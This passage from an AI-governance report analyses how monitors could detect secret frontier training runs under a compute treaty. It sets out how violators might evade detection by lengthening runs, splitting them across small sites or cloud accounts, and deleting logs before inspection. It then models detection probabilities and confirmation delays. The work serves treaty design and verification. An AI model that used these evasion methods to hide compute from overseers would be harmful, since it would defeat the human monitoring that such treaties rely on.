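|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 1.37-fold | 3-fold | 3.5-fold | 4.5 months |
| Treaty that slows everything | 1.06-fold | 1.5-fold | 1.03-fold | 24 months |
| Treaty, software still improves 3-fold | 1.06-fold | 3-fold | 1.03-fold | 10 months |
| Treaty, software improves 10-fold | 1.06-fold | 10-fold | 1.03-fold | 5 months |

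Software progress matters most under a treaty, because governments can count chips and audit budgets but would find it much harder to stop researchers from having better ideas. If Anson Ho's best guess of 10-fold yearly progress continued, a treaty would hardly lengthen the limit.

The current limit of 4.5 months may also be too short for a secret project. A state with a fixed stock of hidden chips gains nothing by waiting for better hardware or a bigger budget, so only software progress counts in its case. If software improves 3-fold a year, its limit would be about 11 months. The formula gives only an upper limit, and the test on 95 past runs found that it does not describe how developers choose run lengths.

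A treaty that works therefore makes longer runs worthwhile, which gives monitors more time. If the detection rate stayed at 5 per cent a month, stretching a run from 4.5 to 24 months would raise the chance of discovery during training from 21 to 71 per cent. A five-month confirmation would also fit within a two-year run but outlast a 4.5-month one.

In return for taking two years, the violator needs less than a fifth of the chips. This matters most for sites near the limit of what satellites can recognise. A 10-megawatt site would take 11 to 19 months to reach 10^26 FLOP, which is too long to be attractive at today's pace but fits within Rahman's two years. Under a successful treaty, monitors could no longer assume that a run of that size needs a site they can recognise from above. They would have to rely more on chip records and people.

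Rahman also argues that a longer operation gives whistleblowers, inspectors and financial investigators more chances to detect it, while a faster one needs more hardware and sites. Rahman expects at least some violators, including those training the most capable models, to choose long runs.

### One run at many sites

In an ordinary data centre, chips combine their results after every training step, which requires links thousands of times faster than a home internet connection. Epoch AI calculates in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) that sites exchanging their full results at typical home upload speeds would need about 5,000 years to train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3.

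Low-communication training avoids most of this traffic. Each site trains its own copy of the model on a share of the data for many steps. It then sends the other sites a compressed summary of how its copy has changed, and all of them continue from the average. In an early version, sites communicated 500 times less often with only a small loss in performance.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś et al., 2025) distinguishes two groups that might train this way, large companies linking their own data centres and communities pooling computers over the internet. Companies are already doing it. Google DeepMind (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, and the model's test results matched those of conventional training. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the biggest clusters are outgrowing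 single data centres and that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks to connect regions. Traffic between distant AI sites is therefore becoming normal, so monitors cannot treat it as suspicious in itself.

Companies split runs mostly because a single site can't get enough power. In *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, Epoch AI describes a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites, but expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first. A violator would instead split a run to keep every site small, which is less efficient.

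The inefficiency comes from the copies drifting apart while each site trains alone, because averaging them then wastes some of the work. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the training compute, so the violator needs 1.5 times as much. A naive extrapolation to 10,000 sites gives six times as much. The one large measurement over home connections is more favourable to the violator. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes training an 8.6-billion-parameter model over 40 days on 330 contributed machines, most of them with consumer GPUs, which joined and left throughout. The run processed 63 per cent as much text per unit of computing as a conventional H100 cluster would have, so it needed about 1.6 times the compute.

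The exposure formula extends to this case. Suppose a violator divides a cluster equally among *m* sites, monitors look for each one independently, and finding any of them counts as discovery. Each site's detection rate falls by a factor of *m*^*a*, but there are *m* sites to find. Epoch AI's two efficiency figures imply that the compute needed grows roughly as *m*^0.2. If the violator makes up the loss by running for longer,

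total exposure ∝ *m*^(1 − *a*) × *m*^0.2 = *m*^(1.2 − *a*).

Splitting thus helps the violator only if *a* is above about 1.2, a slightly higher threshold than for stretching. Sites just above 10 megawatts would probably exceed it, because satellites become much less useful below that size. The formula doesn't apply to chip records, because they might reveal the project through its total purchases, which inefficiency increases.

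### How far the evidence on splitting reaches

The largest published run of this kind is still far below the frontier. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens (pieces of text) over ordinary internet links. Participants could come and go, and a blockchain-based scheme rewarded them for the computing they contributed. Rahman puts the run at 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about 700 times less than Grok 3. Later projects on the open internet, including Agora and Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, produced smaller models.

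Covenant-72B is good for its size. It scored 67 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 66 per cent for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained on nearly twice as much text. But Llama 2 dates from 2023, and it did better on several other tests. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the two models also differ in data and training recipes, so the comparison is not controlled.

Epoch AI found in December 2025 that the computing used in the largest internet-based training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier models. At those rates, the roughly 1,000-fold gap would close in about five years. Epoch AI still thinks these projects are unlikely to catch up this decade, because they would struggle to gather enough chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project in history, could have performed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days at its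 peak.

A government could gather chips more easily than such projects can, though probably not by borrowing ordinary devices. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* cites an estimate from Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a deal between the United States and China, that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 per cent of all the phones and computers in the world. The post argues that no government could enlist that many devices in secret. The realistic worry is a state with thousands of AI chips spread over small sites.

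Rahman modelled a training run split across sites and found that a well-funded developer could cross existing and proposed compute thresholds using only sites smaller than every proposed registration size. The modelled cost rises steeply with the compute threshold.

The finding comes from a simulator, and Rahman acknowledges how far it extrapolates. Its efficiency estimates rest on experiments with models of at most 16 billion parameters and at most 16 copies, while the simulated runs use models 10 to 300 times that size and up to 250 times as many copies. Rahman also assumes the violator has enough good training text for 10^26 FLOP, which would take tens of trillions of tokens, more than anyone has so far assembled from the open web. A violator who had to reuse text would get a somewhat worse model.

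The extrapolations could be wrong in either direction. Rahman describes them as mostly pessimistic about the violator's efficiency, and Covenant-72B supports this, because it compressed its updates 146-fold with almost no loss when the simulator had assumed 16-fold. But less favourable assumptions about splitting a single copy of the model between sites would halve the useful result of the largest simulated runs.

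The evidence that a divided run could break a compute limit is therefore strongest for the lowest thresholds. A run of 10^24 FLOP is only about twice the size of Covenant-72B, a run of 10^25 about 20 times, and a run of 10^26 about 200 times. This is a problem for strict treaties, because the low limits they would set are the ones a divided run could most plausibly break.

A divided run that crosses a compute threshold may also produce a weaker model than others train with the same compute. Small sites limit how large a model can be, so the violator trains a small model for too long. Rahman estimates, using a simulator, that a divided run equivalent to 10^26 FLOP would produce a model about as good as a well-planned run of 2 × 10^25 in one data centre. Rahman thinks the simulator overstates the loss from modest overtraining, which developers often choose because smaller models are cheaper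 to run. The lower figure is still more relevant to a treaty meant to limit capability.

### Runs split across cloud accounts

A developer without its own chips could rent them and split the run among several accounts or cloud companies. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, compare this to splitting a large bank deposit into small ones to avoid a reporting rule. They think providers could detect it, assuming that fewer than ten companies can host frontier training and that these companies check their customers' identities, keep basic records of each job, and share reports on large jobs with one another or a regulator.

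The method has two stages:

1. The provider marks a job as possible training if its total FLOP, its speed or the bandwidth between its servers exceeds a set limit. For a rule that applies at 10^26 FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10^24 for a single job.
2. The provider adds up all the marked jobs of one customer. It counts jobs that follow one another as a single run, and does the same for simultaneous jobs that exchange more than a set amount of data. If the total or the combined speed is too high, a person investigates.

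Disguising a training job can add activity but cannot remove the computing that training needs, so a disguised job still exceeds the limits. Seferis and Fist accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer runs. They think the number of false alarms would be manageable because few customers can afford frontier training.

The limit on speed determines how soon the method can detect a run. In the worked example, a provider counting only total FLOP would have to wait two months for the run to pass 10^26. A provider applying a limit on speed could detect it in the first reporting period. Seferis and Fist would set the limit so that a frontier model took at least three to four years to train. A run of 10^26 FLOP over three years at 40 per cent utilisation needs about 2,600 H100-equivalents, and the worked example uses 19 times as many.

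They regard a three-year run as effectively safe because the state of the art would have moved on by the time it finished. That is easy to accept at the current rates Rahman gives, at which better chips, better software and bigger budgets together multiply the effective compute of frontier runs about 3,000-fold in three years. At the treaty rates, the increase is only about fourfold, so a model that took three years to train would still be close to the frontier. Providers would therefore have to set a lower speed limit under a treaty than they would need now.

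Seferis and Fist acknowledge that their method fails if the parts of a run can train with almost no exchange of data. They consider this unlikely at the frontier, and argue that even a 1,000-fold cut in traffic would leave plenty to detect. But their examples of divided training involved models of at most a billion parameters. Covenant-72B has 72 billion, and by exchanging compressed updates only once every 30 steps, it used about 4,400 times less traffic than conventional training would have. Providers could drop the data condition and add up everything a customer runs, but they would then have to investigate more innocent customers.

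The method also depends on knowing who the customer is. Huawei bought its chip dies through front companies, and a government could rent computing power the same way. If the government owns the chips or controls the provider, the method doesn't apply.

### Registration thresholds and the cost of more sites

A registration threshold is the size above which a cluster's owner must report it. A US executive order, in force from October 2023 to January 2025, set the threshold at 10^20 operations per second, about 100,000 H100-equivalents. The draft treaty sets it at 16 H100-equivalents, roughly 6,000 times lower.

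An undeclared site above the registration threshold is a violation by itself, but monitors who find one below it must still show that it belongs to a larger run. A lower threshold forces a violator to split a run across more sites, each with its own staff and deliveries, but it also makes more honest owners register.

Every threshold so far measures only computing speed. Rahman recommends also counting memory, which determines how large a model a site can hold. Rahman estimates that this would force a violator to run about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality, and would raise the cost of an illicit 10^25 FLOP run by about half. Ordinary research workstations and most single servers would stay exempt.

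A chip registry would be especially useful against a divided run, because dividing a run makes it less efficient and the violator has to obtain more chips. Rahman rates a registry with location checks as highly effective against private developers but only moderately effective against states. A violator could still use chips that predate the registry, because a divided run can combine old and new hardware.

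Whistleblowers become more valuable as the number of sites grows, because each site needs people to equip and maintain it. Suppose a project has 1,000 sites with two people each, and each person has the 1-in-10,000 monthly chance of revealing it used in the earlier table. Over two years, the chance of at least one disclosure is about 99 per cent. If site staff know so little that each is ten times less likely to reveal the project, the chance is 38 per cent. Rahman rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against private developers but of low effectiveness against states, because one country's programme has trouble reaching insiders in another.

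Finding one site can expose the others through its records, suppliers and staff, but it may not stop the run. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), the paper on the method Google used across its four regions, shows that training can continue through constant hardware failures, and losing a site to inspectors would affect the run in much the same way. Rahman therefore advises inspecting all the suspected sites at once. Monitors who found one site would have to keep quiet about it until they had traced the rest.

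## From first suspicion to a finding others accept

The worked example allowed monitors five months to turn their first signal into a finding firm enough to act on. They need that time because a first signal can usually be explained innocently. A large power load may belong to an ordinary data centre, and a batch of missing chips may be a bookkeeping error. A human source can be mistaken, or can lie for money. Baker and colleagues warn that rewards for whistleblowers could encourage false allegations, and suggest paying only when monitors can confirm the story independently.

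### Why most first alarms are false

Suppose monitors have a list of 2,000 suspect sites, and 1 in 200 hides a forbidden cluster. Their test flags 90 per cent of the sites with clusters and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. It will flag 9 of the 10 sites with clusters and about 100 of the 1,990 innocent ones, so only about 8 per cent of the flagged sites will have a cluster.

The 1 in 200 ratio is invented and may be too favourable. If one hidden site were among the 335 to 1,325 large data centres in the estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, the chance that a flagged site was the hidden one would be only 1 to 5 per cent.

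A second test helps a great deal if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. Each positive result multiplies the odds that a site is real by 0.90/0.05, or 18, starting from odds of 1 to 199:

| Independent tests that flag the site | Chance that the site is real | Share of real sites that every test catches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 90% |
| 2 | 62% | 81% |
| 3 | 97% | 73% |

Demanding more tests also means missing more real sites, as the last column shows.

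Independent tests are hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten treat satellite images and power records as independent, because a building that looks ordinary may still draw an unusual amount of power. Using both therefore helps in searching for hidden sites, but it does less to reduce false alarms, since both tests would probably flag a cryptocurrency mine, which has heavy cooling and a flat load. If the second test also flagged half of the innocent sites flagged by the first, only 14 per cent of the sites flagged twice would be real. A different kind of evidence, such as chip purchases or information from an engineer who works at the site, would be a better second source.

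### Kumchang-ri

In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and new reactors. Four years later, American officials suspected it was building a secret reactor in tunnels near Kumchang-ri, 40 kilometres from its main nuclear centre at Yongbyon.

According to NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*, satellites photographed construction at the site as early as 1989. Suspicion grew when analysts learned that the military crew that had built Yongbyon was also working there. The volume of excavated soil suggested a space large enough for a reactor, and some analysts thought the dams and pipeline nearby were for cooling it. Any large underground military project could have produced all of these clues, even though they seemed to support one another.

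In November 1998 the American envoy, Charles Kartman, spoke of "compelling evidence" that the site was for nuclear work, according to CBS News' *The Last Front Of The Cold War*. North Korea demanded $300 million to allow an inspection. The United States refused to pay, and the two governments reached a deal on 16 March 1999, after four rounds of talks. Arms Control Association's *U.S., N. Korea Reach Agreement On Suspect Site Inspection* describes the public terms as access in return for a project to improve potato growing. The United States also sent several hundred thousand tons of food, which it said was unconnected to the deal.

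The American team of 14 entered the site on 20 May and finished on the evening of 22 May. It measured and filmed all the underground areas of the main complex and found almost nothing but bare rock, with no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment. On 25 June the State Department reported that the site did not violate the 1994 agreement "at present", in a statement reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999). The tunnels were unsuitable for a reactor, but with substantial modifications North Korea could have used them to extract plutonium, according to the Federation of American Scientists' page *Kumchangni*. A second team visited in May 2000 and found the site unchanged.

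*North Korea's Nuclear Program* (Froscher, 2019), an article by a retired CIA analyst, partly attributes the mistake to a belief that came before the evidence. The director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, which identified the site as nuclear, had told Congress in 1994 that North Korea would continue its weapons programme whatever it signed. Other agencies were less convinced. Although the tunnel was empty, the suspicion nearly led Congress to stop paying for the fuel oil the United States had promised, which could have wrecked the agreement. North Korea's news agency said the visit had put the United States "in an embarrassing position".

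### What a refusal proves

Baker and colleagues note that monitors can presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. Kumchang-ri shows the risk of relying on this too heavily. North Korea refused to cooperate for months over tunnels there that contained nothing forbidden, perhaps because it wanted money or wanted to keep foreigners out of a military site.

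North Korea had also refused access a few years earlier, when it probably did have something to hide. IAEA inspectors first visited Yongbyon in May 1992. They took samples from the plant that separated plutonium, and the results did not match North Korea's declaration. By early 1993 the agency was convinced that there was undeclared plutonium, according to the nuclear analyst David Albright. American satellite images also showed what looked like camouflaged waste sites, and the agency asked to inspect them. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The 1994 agreement postponed the question of past plutonium production for years.

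A refusal therefore raises the probability of a violation, but the size of the increase depends on what the state normally keeps secret. A refusal would be stronger evidence if a treaty had already given inspectors a right of access, since the state would then be breaking a promise.

### How long each step takes

Monitors who have a signal would normally look for a second source, take a closer look from outside, question the state, and then ask for access. For the closer look, Koopmanschap and Barten describe sensors that pick up vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions from cooling equipment and computers. These can help with underground sites, but someone has to place them near the suspected building, so they can't be used to search a whole country.

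The table sets documented times beside the limits in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty.

| Step | Documented time | Limit in the draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a decisive second source | About 2 years (Al Kibar, Syria) | None |
| Getting an answer from the state | Up to 10 days allowed under the Chemical Weapons Convention | 36 hours to acknowledge, 5 days to clarify |
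| Agreeing on access | About 7 months (Kumchang-ri) | None for the decision |
| Getting inspectors to the site | 2 months (Kumchang-ri) | 24 hours after the decision |
| Inspecting | 3 days (Kumchang-ri) | None |
| Analysing the results | 5 weeks (Kumchang-ri) | None |

At Kumchang-ri, about ten months passed between August 1998, when the suspicion was already public, and the published conclusion. Inspectors spent only three days at the site. Without an agreed right of inspection, a reasonable estimate for confirmation is ten months to two years, so the five months in the worked example look optimistic.

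Under the draft treaty, confirmation could take about seven weeks: five days for the state's answer, a week for deliberation, a day for access, three days on site and five weeks for analysis. Nobody has done this for a training run, so experts might examine computer records faster or more slowly than the State Department reviewed its tunnel measurements.

The seven weeks depend on political consent. The draft treaty requires its Executive Council to approve an inspection by consensus, and the council's first members would be the United States and China. Either could apparently block an inspection of its own territory, although doing so would look suspicious. Under the stricter Chemical Weapons Convention, a state has no right to refuse a short-notice challenge inspection. But Scher points out that no state has ever requested one, so there is no record of how well they work.

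The draft treaty also limits these inspections to 20 a year in each country, unless the council agrees to change the number. If the 2,000 suspect sites were all in one country, inspecting the 109 that failed the first test would take more than five years. About 13 would fail two independent tests, and inspectors could visit them all within a year.

### What a cluster does not show

Monitors can tell from a data centre's chips how much computing it could have done, but they learn very little about what the chips were used for, because the same servers could train a forbidden model in March and answer customers' questions in April. This matters less for an undeclared cluster above a registration threshold, since the cluster is itself a violation. At a declared data centre, monitors have to prove what the chips computed.

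Intelligence agencies have faced a similar problem with nuclear reactors. Froscher recounts that the CIA recognised in April 1984 that a reactor under construction at Yongbyon could produce plutonium for weapons. As late as March 1989, its analysts wrote that the reactor might be for civilian power. American assessments did not treat North Korea's weapons programme as a fact until December 1991, more than seven years after the first warning, and the declassified documents don't explain what changed.

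A training run leaves no residue like the plutonium at Yongbyon. Its owner could delete the logs and saved copies of the model within hours, before inspectors arrived even under a 24-hour rule. The draft treaty would let officials search people and vehicles leaving the site during those 24 hours, but a model with 400 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 0.8 terabytes and fits on one small drive.

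Monitors therefore need to collect records that the owner cannot delete, and to start before they suspect anything. The boundary tap that Cankaya and colleagues propose would provide such records, because monitors could check its timestamped hashes against the declared work months later. Power readings stored outside the operator's control would also survive. Scher and Thiergart caution that site-wide readings are ineffective if other power-intensive work shares the building. They suggest keeping AI work in separate data centres, which they think is feasible within one to two years.

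### Responses to an ambiguous finding

An appendix by Baker and colleagues sets out what monitors could do with evidence that is suggestive but inconclusive. The options become more drastic down the list:

1. Ask for clarification, ideally through a permanent commission of experts from both sides, which arms control specialists have found useful.
2. Investigate the suspicious site or organisation more closely, for example by sampling more chips, interviewing more staff or assigning more satellites and analysts to it.
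3. Use more intrusive checks than the agreement normally allows. Automated tests could report more than a yes or no, and more people could examine the declarations. In the end, monitors might read the developer's code.
4. Demand that the state switch off some or all of its clusters during the investigation.
5. Impose part of a penalty, or impose the whole penalty with some probability, so that a state cannot break the agreement through a series of violations that are each too ambiguous to punish.

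Baker and colleagues expect clarification and political discussion to take days. The second option also gives operators a reason to keep good records, since investigations are a burden. The third option gives up some of the confidentiality that would persuade states to sign.

The switch-off is the only one of the five that directly stops a run while monitors check, but it is expensive. At $2 an hour for each H100, a price Baker and colleagues use in another calculation, idling 100,000 chips costs about $4.8 million a day. A seven-week investigation would cost around $235 million, nearly all of it wasted if the alarm was false. Monitors could reduce the cost by demanding a pause just long enough to copy the logs and inspect a sample of chips. A switch-off also works only at data centres the monitors know about.

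Partial penalties would fall on honest states too. If a test wrongly flagged 5 per cent of innocent sites, an honest state with 100 declared data centres would get about five false flags each time monitors ran the test. A penalty for each would soon make the agreement unpopular, so partial penalties need a test with far fewer false alarms.

### Acting early or waiting

Let *p* be the probability that a suspected site is real, *M* the harm of missing a real run, and *F* the harm of a false accusation. If monitors must choose now, acting is better when

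*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*.

After one positive test, when *p* is 8 per cent, acting makes sense only if missing a run is at least 11 times as harmful as a false accusation. After two independent positive tests, acting makes sense even if missing a run is somewhat less harmful than a false accusation.

Much of the disagreement is about *M*. The proposed treaty's drafters believe that a secret project could lead to human extinction, so they would accept many false alarms to stop one. Their treaty would allow an inspection on "credible information". It would allow a state to take protective action, which could include sabotage or air strikes, on "credible evidence" that someone is trying to develop superintelligence. Military action is meant as a last resort, and a state should first try measures such as sanctions, except in emergencies. The council would review each action for necessity and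 proportion, and the state would have to explain its reasons publicly. A government that sees a forbidden run mainly as a commercial advantage for a rival would want much stronger evidence, even for sanctions.

The harms included in *F* are another reason to wait. A false accusation can damage an agreement that was working, as it nearly did in 1998, and makes the next accusation less credible. It may also expose a source. South Korea's president, Kim Dae-jung, argued for patience over Kumchang-ri because the evidence was inconclusive, and he turned out to be right. Waiting can also produce better evidence, a benefit not included in the inequality.

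Short runs weaken the argument for waiting for better evidence. Waiting ten months did the United States little harm at Kumchang-ri, where the tunnels were still unfinished. After the same wait, a four-month training run would be over, and its logs might be gone. Questioning the state early is also risky, because it warns the owner to start deleting files.

Monitors can avoid some of this dilemma by matching the response to the probability. A false alarm does little harm if it leads only to a polite question or a closer look, so 8 per cent may be enough for those. Sanctions would need a probability closer to the 97 per cent that three independent tests give, and military action would need a higher one. For a short run at a declared site, monitors should copy the records before they ask the state anything. They can do this only if the agreement already places those records beyond the owner's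 control.

The parties would also have to agree beforehand on what counts as enough evidence. In November 1993 American intelligence agencies reportedly put the chance that North Korea already had one or two nuclear weapons at "better than even". The State Department's analysts dissented, and three officials who worked on the policy later dismissed the estimate as precise but not accurate. If agencies of one government could not agree on what such a probability meant, rival governments are unlikely to agree during a crisis.

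## Combining the signals into one estimate

A government deciding whether to rely on a treaty needs to know how likely monitors are to find a secret run in time. Calculating that chance requires three terms. Daley (2026) writes in *Proving the Negative* that the parties must decide how large an undeclared run monitors have to detect, with what probability, and how quickly. Nuclear inspectors work to similar terms. The International Atomic Energy Agency's core task is the timely detection of diverted material in significant quantities, according to Panda (2026) in *Trust, but P(verify)*.

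The estimate below fixes the size at 50,000 H100-equivalents, as in the earlier example, and works out how the probability depends on time.

### The detection-rate model

If the detection rate *r*, the monthly chance of discovering a still-hidden project, stays constant,

chance of discovery by month *t* = 1 − e^(−*rt*)

where e is about 2.718. The term e^(−*rt*) is the chance that the project is still hidden after *t* months.

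The average lag is 1/*r*, so an average lag of 12 months means a rate of 1/12, or about 8 per cent a month. By month 21, *rt* is 1.75 and e^(−1.75) is 0.17, so the chance of discovery is 83 per cent.

The average lag is longer than the median, because a few projects that stay hidden for years pull the average up. In this model the median is 0.69/*r*. If the average lag is 12 months, monitors find half of all projects within about eight months.

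### Adding the channels together

Each source of evidence, or channel, has its own rate. If the channels are independent, the chance that all of them miss a project is the product of their separate chances of missing it, and multiplying the e^(−*rt*) terms adds up the rates:

*r* = *r*₁ + *r*₂ + *r*₃ + …

Reliability engineers use the same rule for a machine that stops when any one of its parts fails. The machine's failure rate is the sum of its parts' failure rates (Trindade, 2010, *Exploring Reliability with JMP*).

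Suppose satellites, chip records and human sources, each used alone, would take 36 months on average to reveal a project. Each has a detection rate of 1/36 per month, and the three rates add up to 1/12 per month, so the average lag with all three is 12 months.

In practice, detection channels overlap, so this sum is too high. Analysts often use an insider's tip to decide where to point a satellite, and the Federation of American Scientists describes satellite imagery as another layer of evidence on top of existing lists of data centres. An analyst who credits both the tip and the resulting image counts one discovery twice.

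If half of each channel's discoveries start from the same shared tips, the analyst should count that half once. The total rate is then 3 × 1/72 + 1/72 = 1/18 per month, and the average lag is 18 months. If all three channels depended entirely on the same tips, the average lag would be 36 months, the same as with one channel.

A state that is good at hiding from one channel is also likely to be good at hiding from the others. The sum of the channels' detection rates is therefore an upper limit on the combined rate, and the rate of the fastest single channel is the lower limit.

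### The worked estimate

The estimate assumes that a run lasts three months, about as long as the largest runs since 2023, and that confirmation takes six months. Six months is between the seven weeks the draft treaty might allow and the ten months at Kumchang-ri. The average lag of 12 months and the more pessimistic alternative of 36 months are also assumptions.

To repeat the estimate for any project:

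1. Divide 1 by the average lag to get *r*.
2. Put the preparation time into the formula as *t* to get the chance of a first signal before the run starts.
3. Add the run length to *t* to get the chance of a first signal before the run ends.
4. Subtract the confirmation time from that total to get the chance of a confirmed finding before the run ends. If the result is zero or less, so is the chance.

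The table applies these steps to the three kinds of project, with 18, four and zero months of preparation.

| Project | Average lag (months) | First signal before the run starts | First signal before the run ends | Confirmed finding before the run ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New site | 12 | 78% | 83% | 71% |
| Converted building | 12 | 28% | 44% | 8% |
| Switched data centre | 12 | 0% | 22% | 0% |
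| New site | 36 | 39% | 44% | 34% |
| Converted building | 36 | 11% | 18% | 3% |
| Switched data centre | 36 | 0% | 8% | 0% |

The zeros in the last column come from assuming that confirmation always takes six months. If confirmation times instead vary in the same way as lags, with an average of six months, some cases are confirmed quickly, and the chances with a 12-month lag become 68 per cent for the new site, 20 per cent for the converted building and 5 per cent for the switched data centre.

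Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, say nuclear inspectors aim for a detection probability of about 90 per cent for significant diversions. To reach 90 per cent in this model, the average lag must be no more than the available time divided by 2.3. For the first signal to arrive before the run ends with that probability, the average lag can be at most about nine months at a new site, three months at a converted building and 40 days at a switched data centre. The recorded lags for chip diversions and secret nuclear plants are all much longer than the last two limits.

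Whether 71 per cent is good enough is a political question. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected how much uncertainty a government was willing to accept, and neither came from a technical expert.

### What monthly chip sampling changes

Inspections help most in the case of the switched data centre. If the hidden run uses 5 per cent of the chips at a declared site, inspectors who check 59 random chips there every month have a 95 per cent chance each time of including at least one from the run.

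If each chip saves a copy of the model every ten days on average, the first audit catches the run about 80 per cent of the time. After three audits, the run has almost certainly been caught. The chance of a first signal before the run ends therefore rises from 22 per cent to nearly 100 per cent.

The chance of a confirmed finding stays at zero, because confirmation still takes six months and the run lasts only three. If the parties could confirm a finding in seven weeks, the chance would be about 95 per cent. Sampling and fast confirmation each help little without the other in this case.

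That result holds only if the state must report every run. If the agreement only bans runs above a limit, a state that trains with twice the permitted FLOP crosses the limit after six and a half weeks, and seven weeks of confirmation would end just after training does.

An analyst who thinks there is an even chance that the state will use chips without logging should average the results with and without sampling, which gives about a 61 per cent chance of a first signal.

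None of this is available yet. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a blog post by a self-described non-expert, argues that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. A shutdown would make the switched data centre much easier to detect, since monitors would only have to notice that a closed site was running.

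### Why a constant rate is wrong at the start

If the detection rate is constant, a project that is still undetected is as likely to be detected in its first month as in any later one. But in the first months at a new site, observers can see only a cleared field, and perhaps a few people know what it is for.

The error can be large even when the average lag is right. Suppose monitors can see nothing for six months and then detect at a constant rate of 1/6 per month, so the average lag is still 12 months. The chance of a first signal before the run ends rises from 83 to 92 per cent for the new site, but falls from 44 to 15 per cent for the converted building and from 22 per cent to zero for the switched data centre, because the shorter projects end before or soon after monitors can see anything.

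A better method is to give each stage its own rate, multiply each rate by the length of its stage, and use the sum in place of *rt*. The rates in this example for a new site are invented:

| Stage | Months | Rate per month | Rate × months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing the land and raising the shell | 6 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Fitting out and installing chips | 12 | 0.10 | 1.20 |
| Training | 3 | 0.14 | 0.42 |

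The sum is 1.74, so the chance of a first signal before the run ends is 82 per cent, almost the same as with a constant rate. The chance of a first signal in the first six months is 11 per cent, compared with 39 per cent with a constant rate. The chance of a confirmed finding before the run ends is 64 per cent, down from 71 per cent with a constant rate, because confirmation depends on the early signals.

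A detection rate can also fall over time, because the projects that remain hidden are the hardest to find. In the power-meter simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, the detector caught 44 per cent of runs using the most effective disguise within an hour. At a constant rate, it would have caught 97 per cent within six hours, but it caught only 75 per cent. For 25 of the 200 runs, the evidence did not build up on average, so longer monitoring would not have helped.

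To allow for such projects, an analyst can estimate the share *u* that monitors would never find and multiply the result by (1 − *u*). If *u* is 0.2, the 83 per cent for the new site becomes 66 per cent.

Detection rates can also change from year to year. Allison and Herzog model secret nuclear programmes with a rate that varies over a decade. They assume that tools for evading detection improve smoothly, helped by commercial AI, while detection improves in occasional jumps, usually after a crisis. If data centres follow the same pattern, a lag measured on past cases will be too short for future ones.

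### Setting the inputs from the recorded lags

The main table uses the same average lag for all three projects. This makes them easy to compare but understates the lag for the last two, because fewer channels can detect a converted building than a new site, and fewer still can detect a switched data centre.

For a new site built on Abilene's timetable, satellites would give a first signal between months 8 and 16, which supports an average lag of about 12 months if analysts are already searching the right region. The nuclear cases suggest a longer average of about 27 months, based on dividing their median lag to first intelligence, which was up to 19 months, by 0.69. Average lags of 12 to 27 months give an 83 to 54 per cent chance of a first signal before the run ends. Satellites should add much less to the detection rate for sites below about 10 megawatts.

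Satellite images reveal much less when the run is in a converted building, so the estimate depends on chip records and people. The true average lag for chip diversions could be about 36 months, and a similar figure for people is a reasonable guess. If the two were independent, the combined lag would be 18 months. A lag of 18 months gives a 32 per cent chance of a first signal before the run ends, and a lag of 36 months gives an 18 per cent chance.

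For a switched data centre without inspections, only intelligence and insiders can reveal the run, so a lag of 36 months is more defensible than 12. That gives an 8 per cent chance that the run is detected before it ends. If there is also a one-in-five chance that an intelligence service already has a source in the project and learns of the run at once, the total is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.08, or 26 per cent. Most of that total comes from the analyst's guess about the source.

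These ranges are wide, and the estimate should include them. A single figure such as 44 per cent would not show that most of the inputs are judgements.

### Which input matters most

The chance of a confirmed finding before the run ends depends most on the kind of project. With the same 12-month lag, it is 71 per cent for a new site, 8 per cent for a converted building and zero for a switched data centre.

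Within each kind, the other inputs differ in importance. The table shows how changing one input at a time affects the chance of a confirmed finding before the run ends, starting from the worked estimate's 12-month lag, six-month confirmation and three-month run.

| Input | Range tried | New site | Converted building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average lag | 36 to 6 months | 34% to 92% | 3% to 15% |
| Preparation time | 16 to 34 months (new site), 3 to 8 months (converted building) | 66% to 92% | 0% to 34% |
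| Confirmation time | 10 months to 7 weeks | 60% to 80% | 0% to 36% |
| Run length | 1 to 6 months | 66% to 78% | 0% to 28% |

For a new site, the average lag has by far the largest effect, so better satellites, chip records and sources are worth paying for. For a converted building, monitors gain more from confirming a finding in seven weeks than from cutting the average lag in half. But if confirmation took two years, the chance of catching a run before it ends would be zero at a new site too.

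Small errors in the lag hardly matter. The formula depends only on the available time divided by the average lag, and a 10 per cent error in that ratio changes the result by at most about four percentage points. It is more important to establish whether the lag is closer to 12 months or 36.

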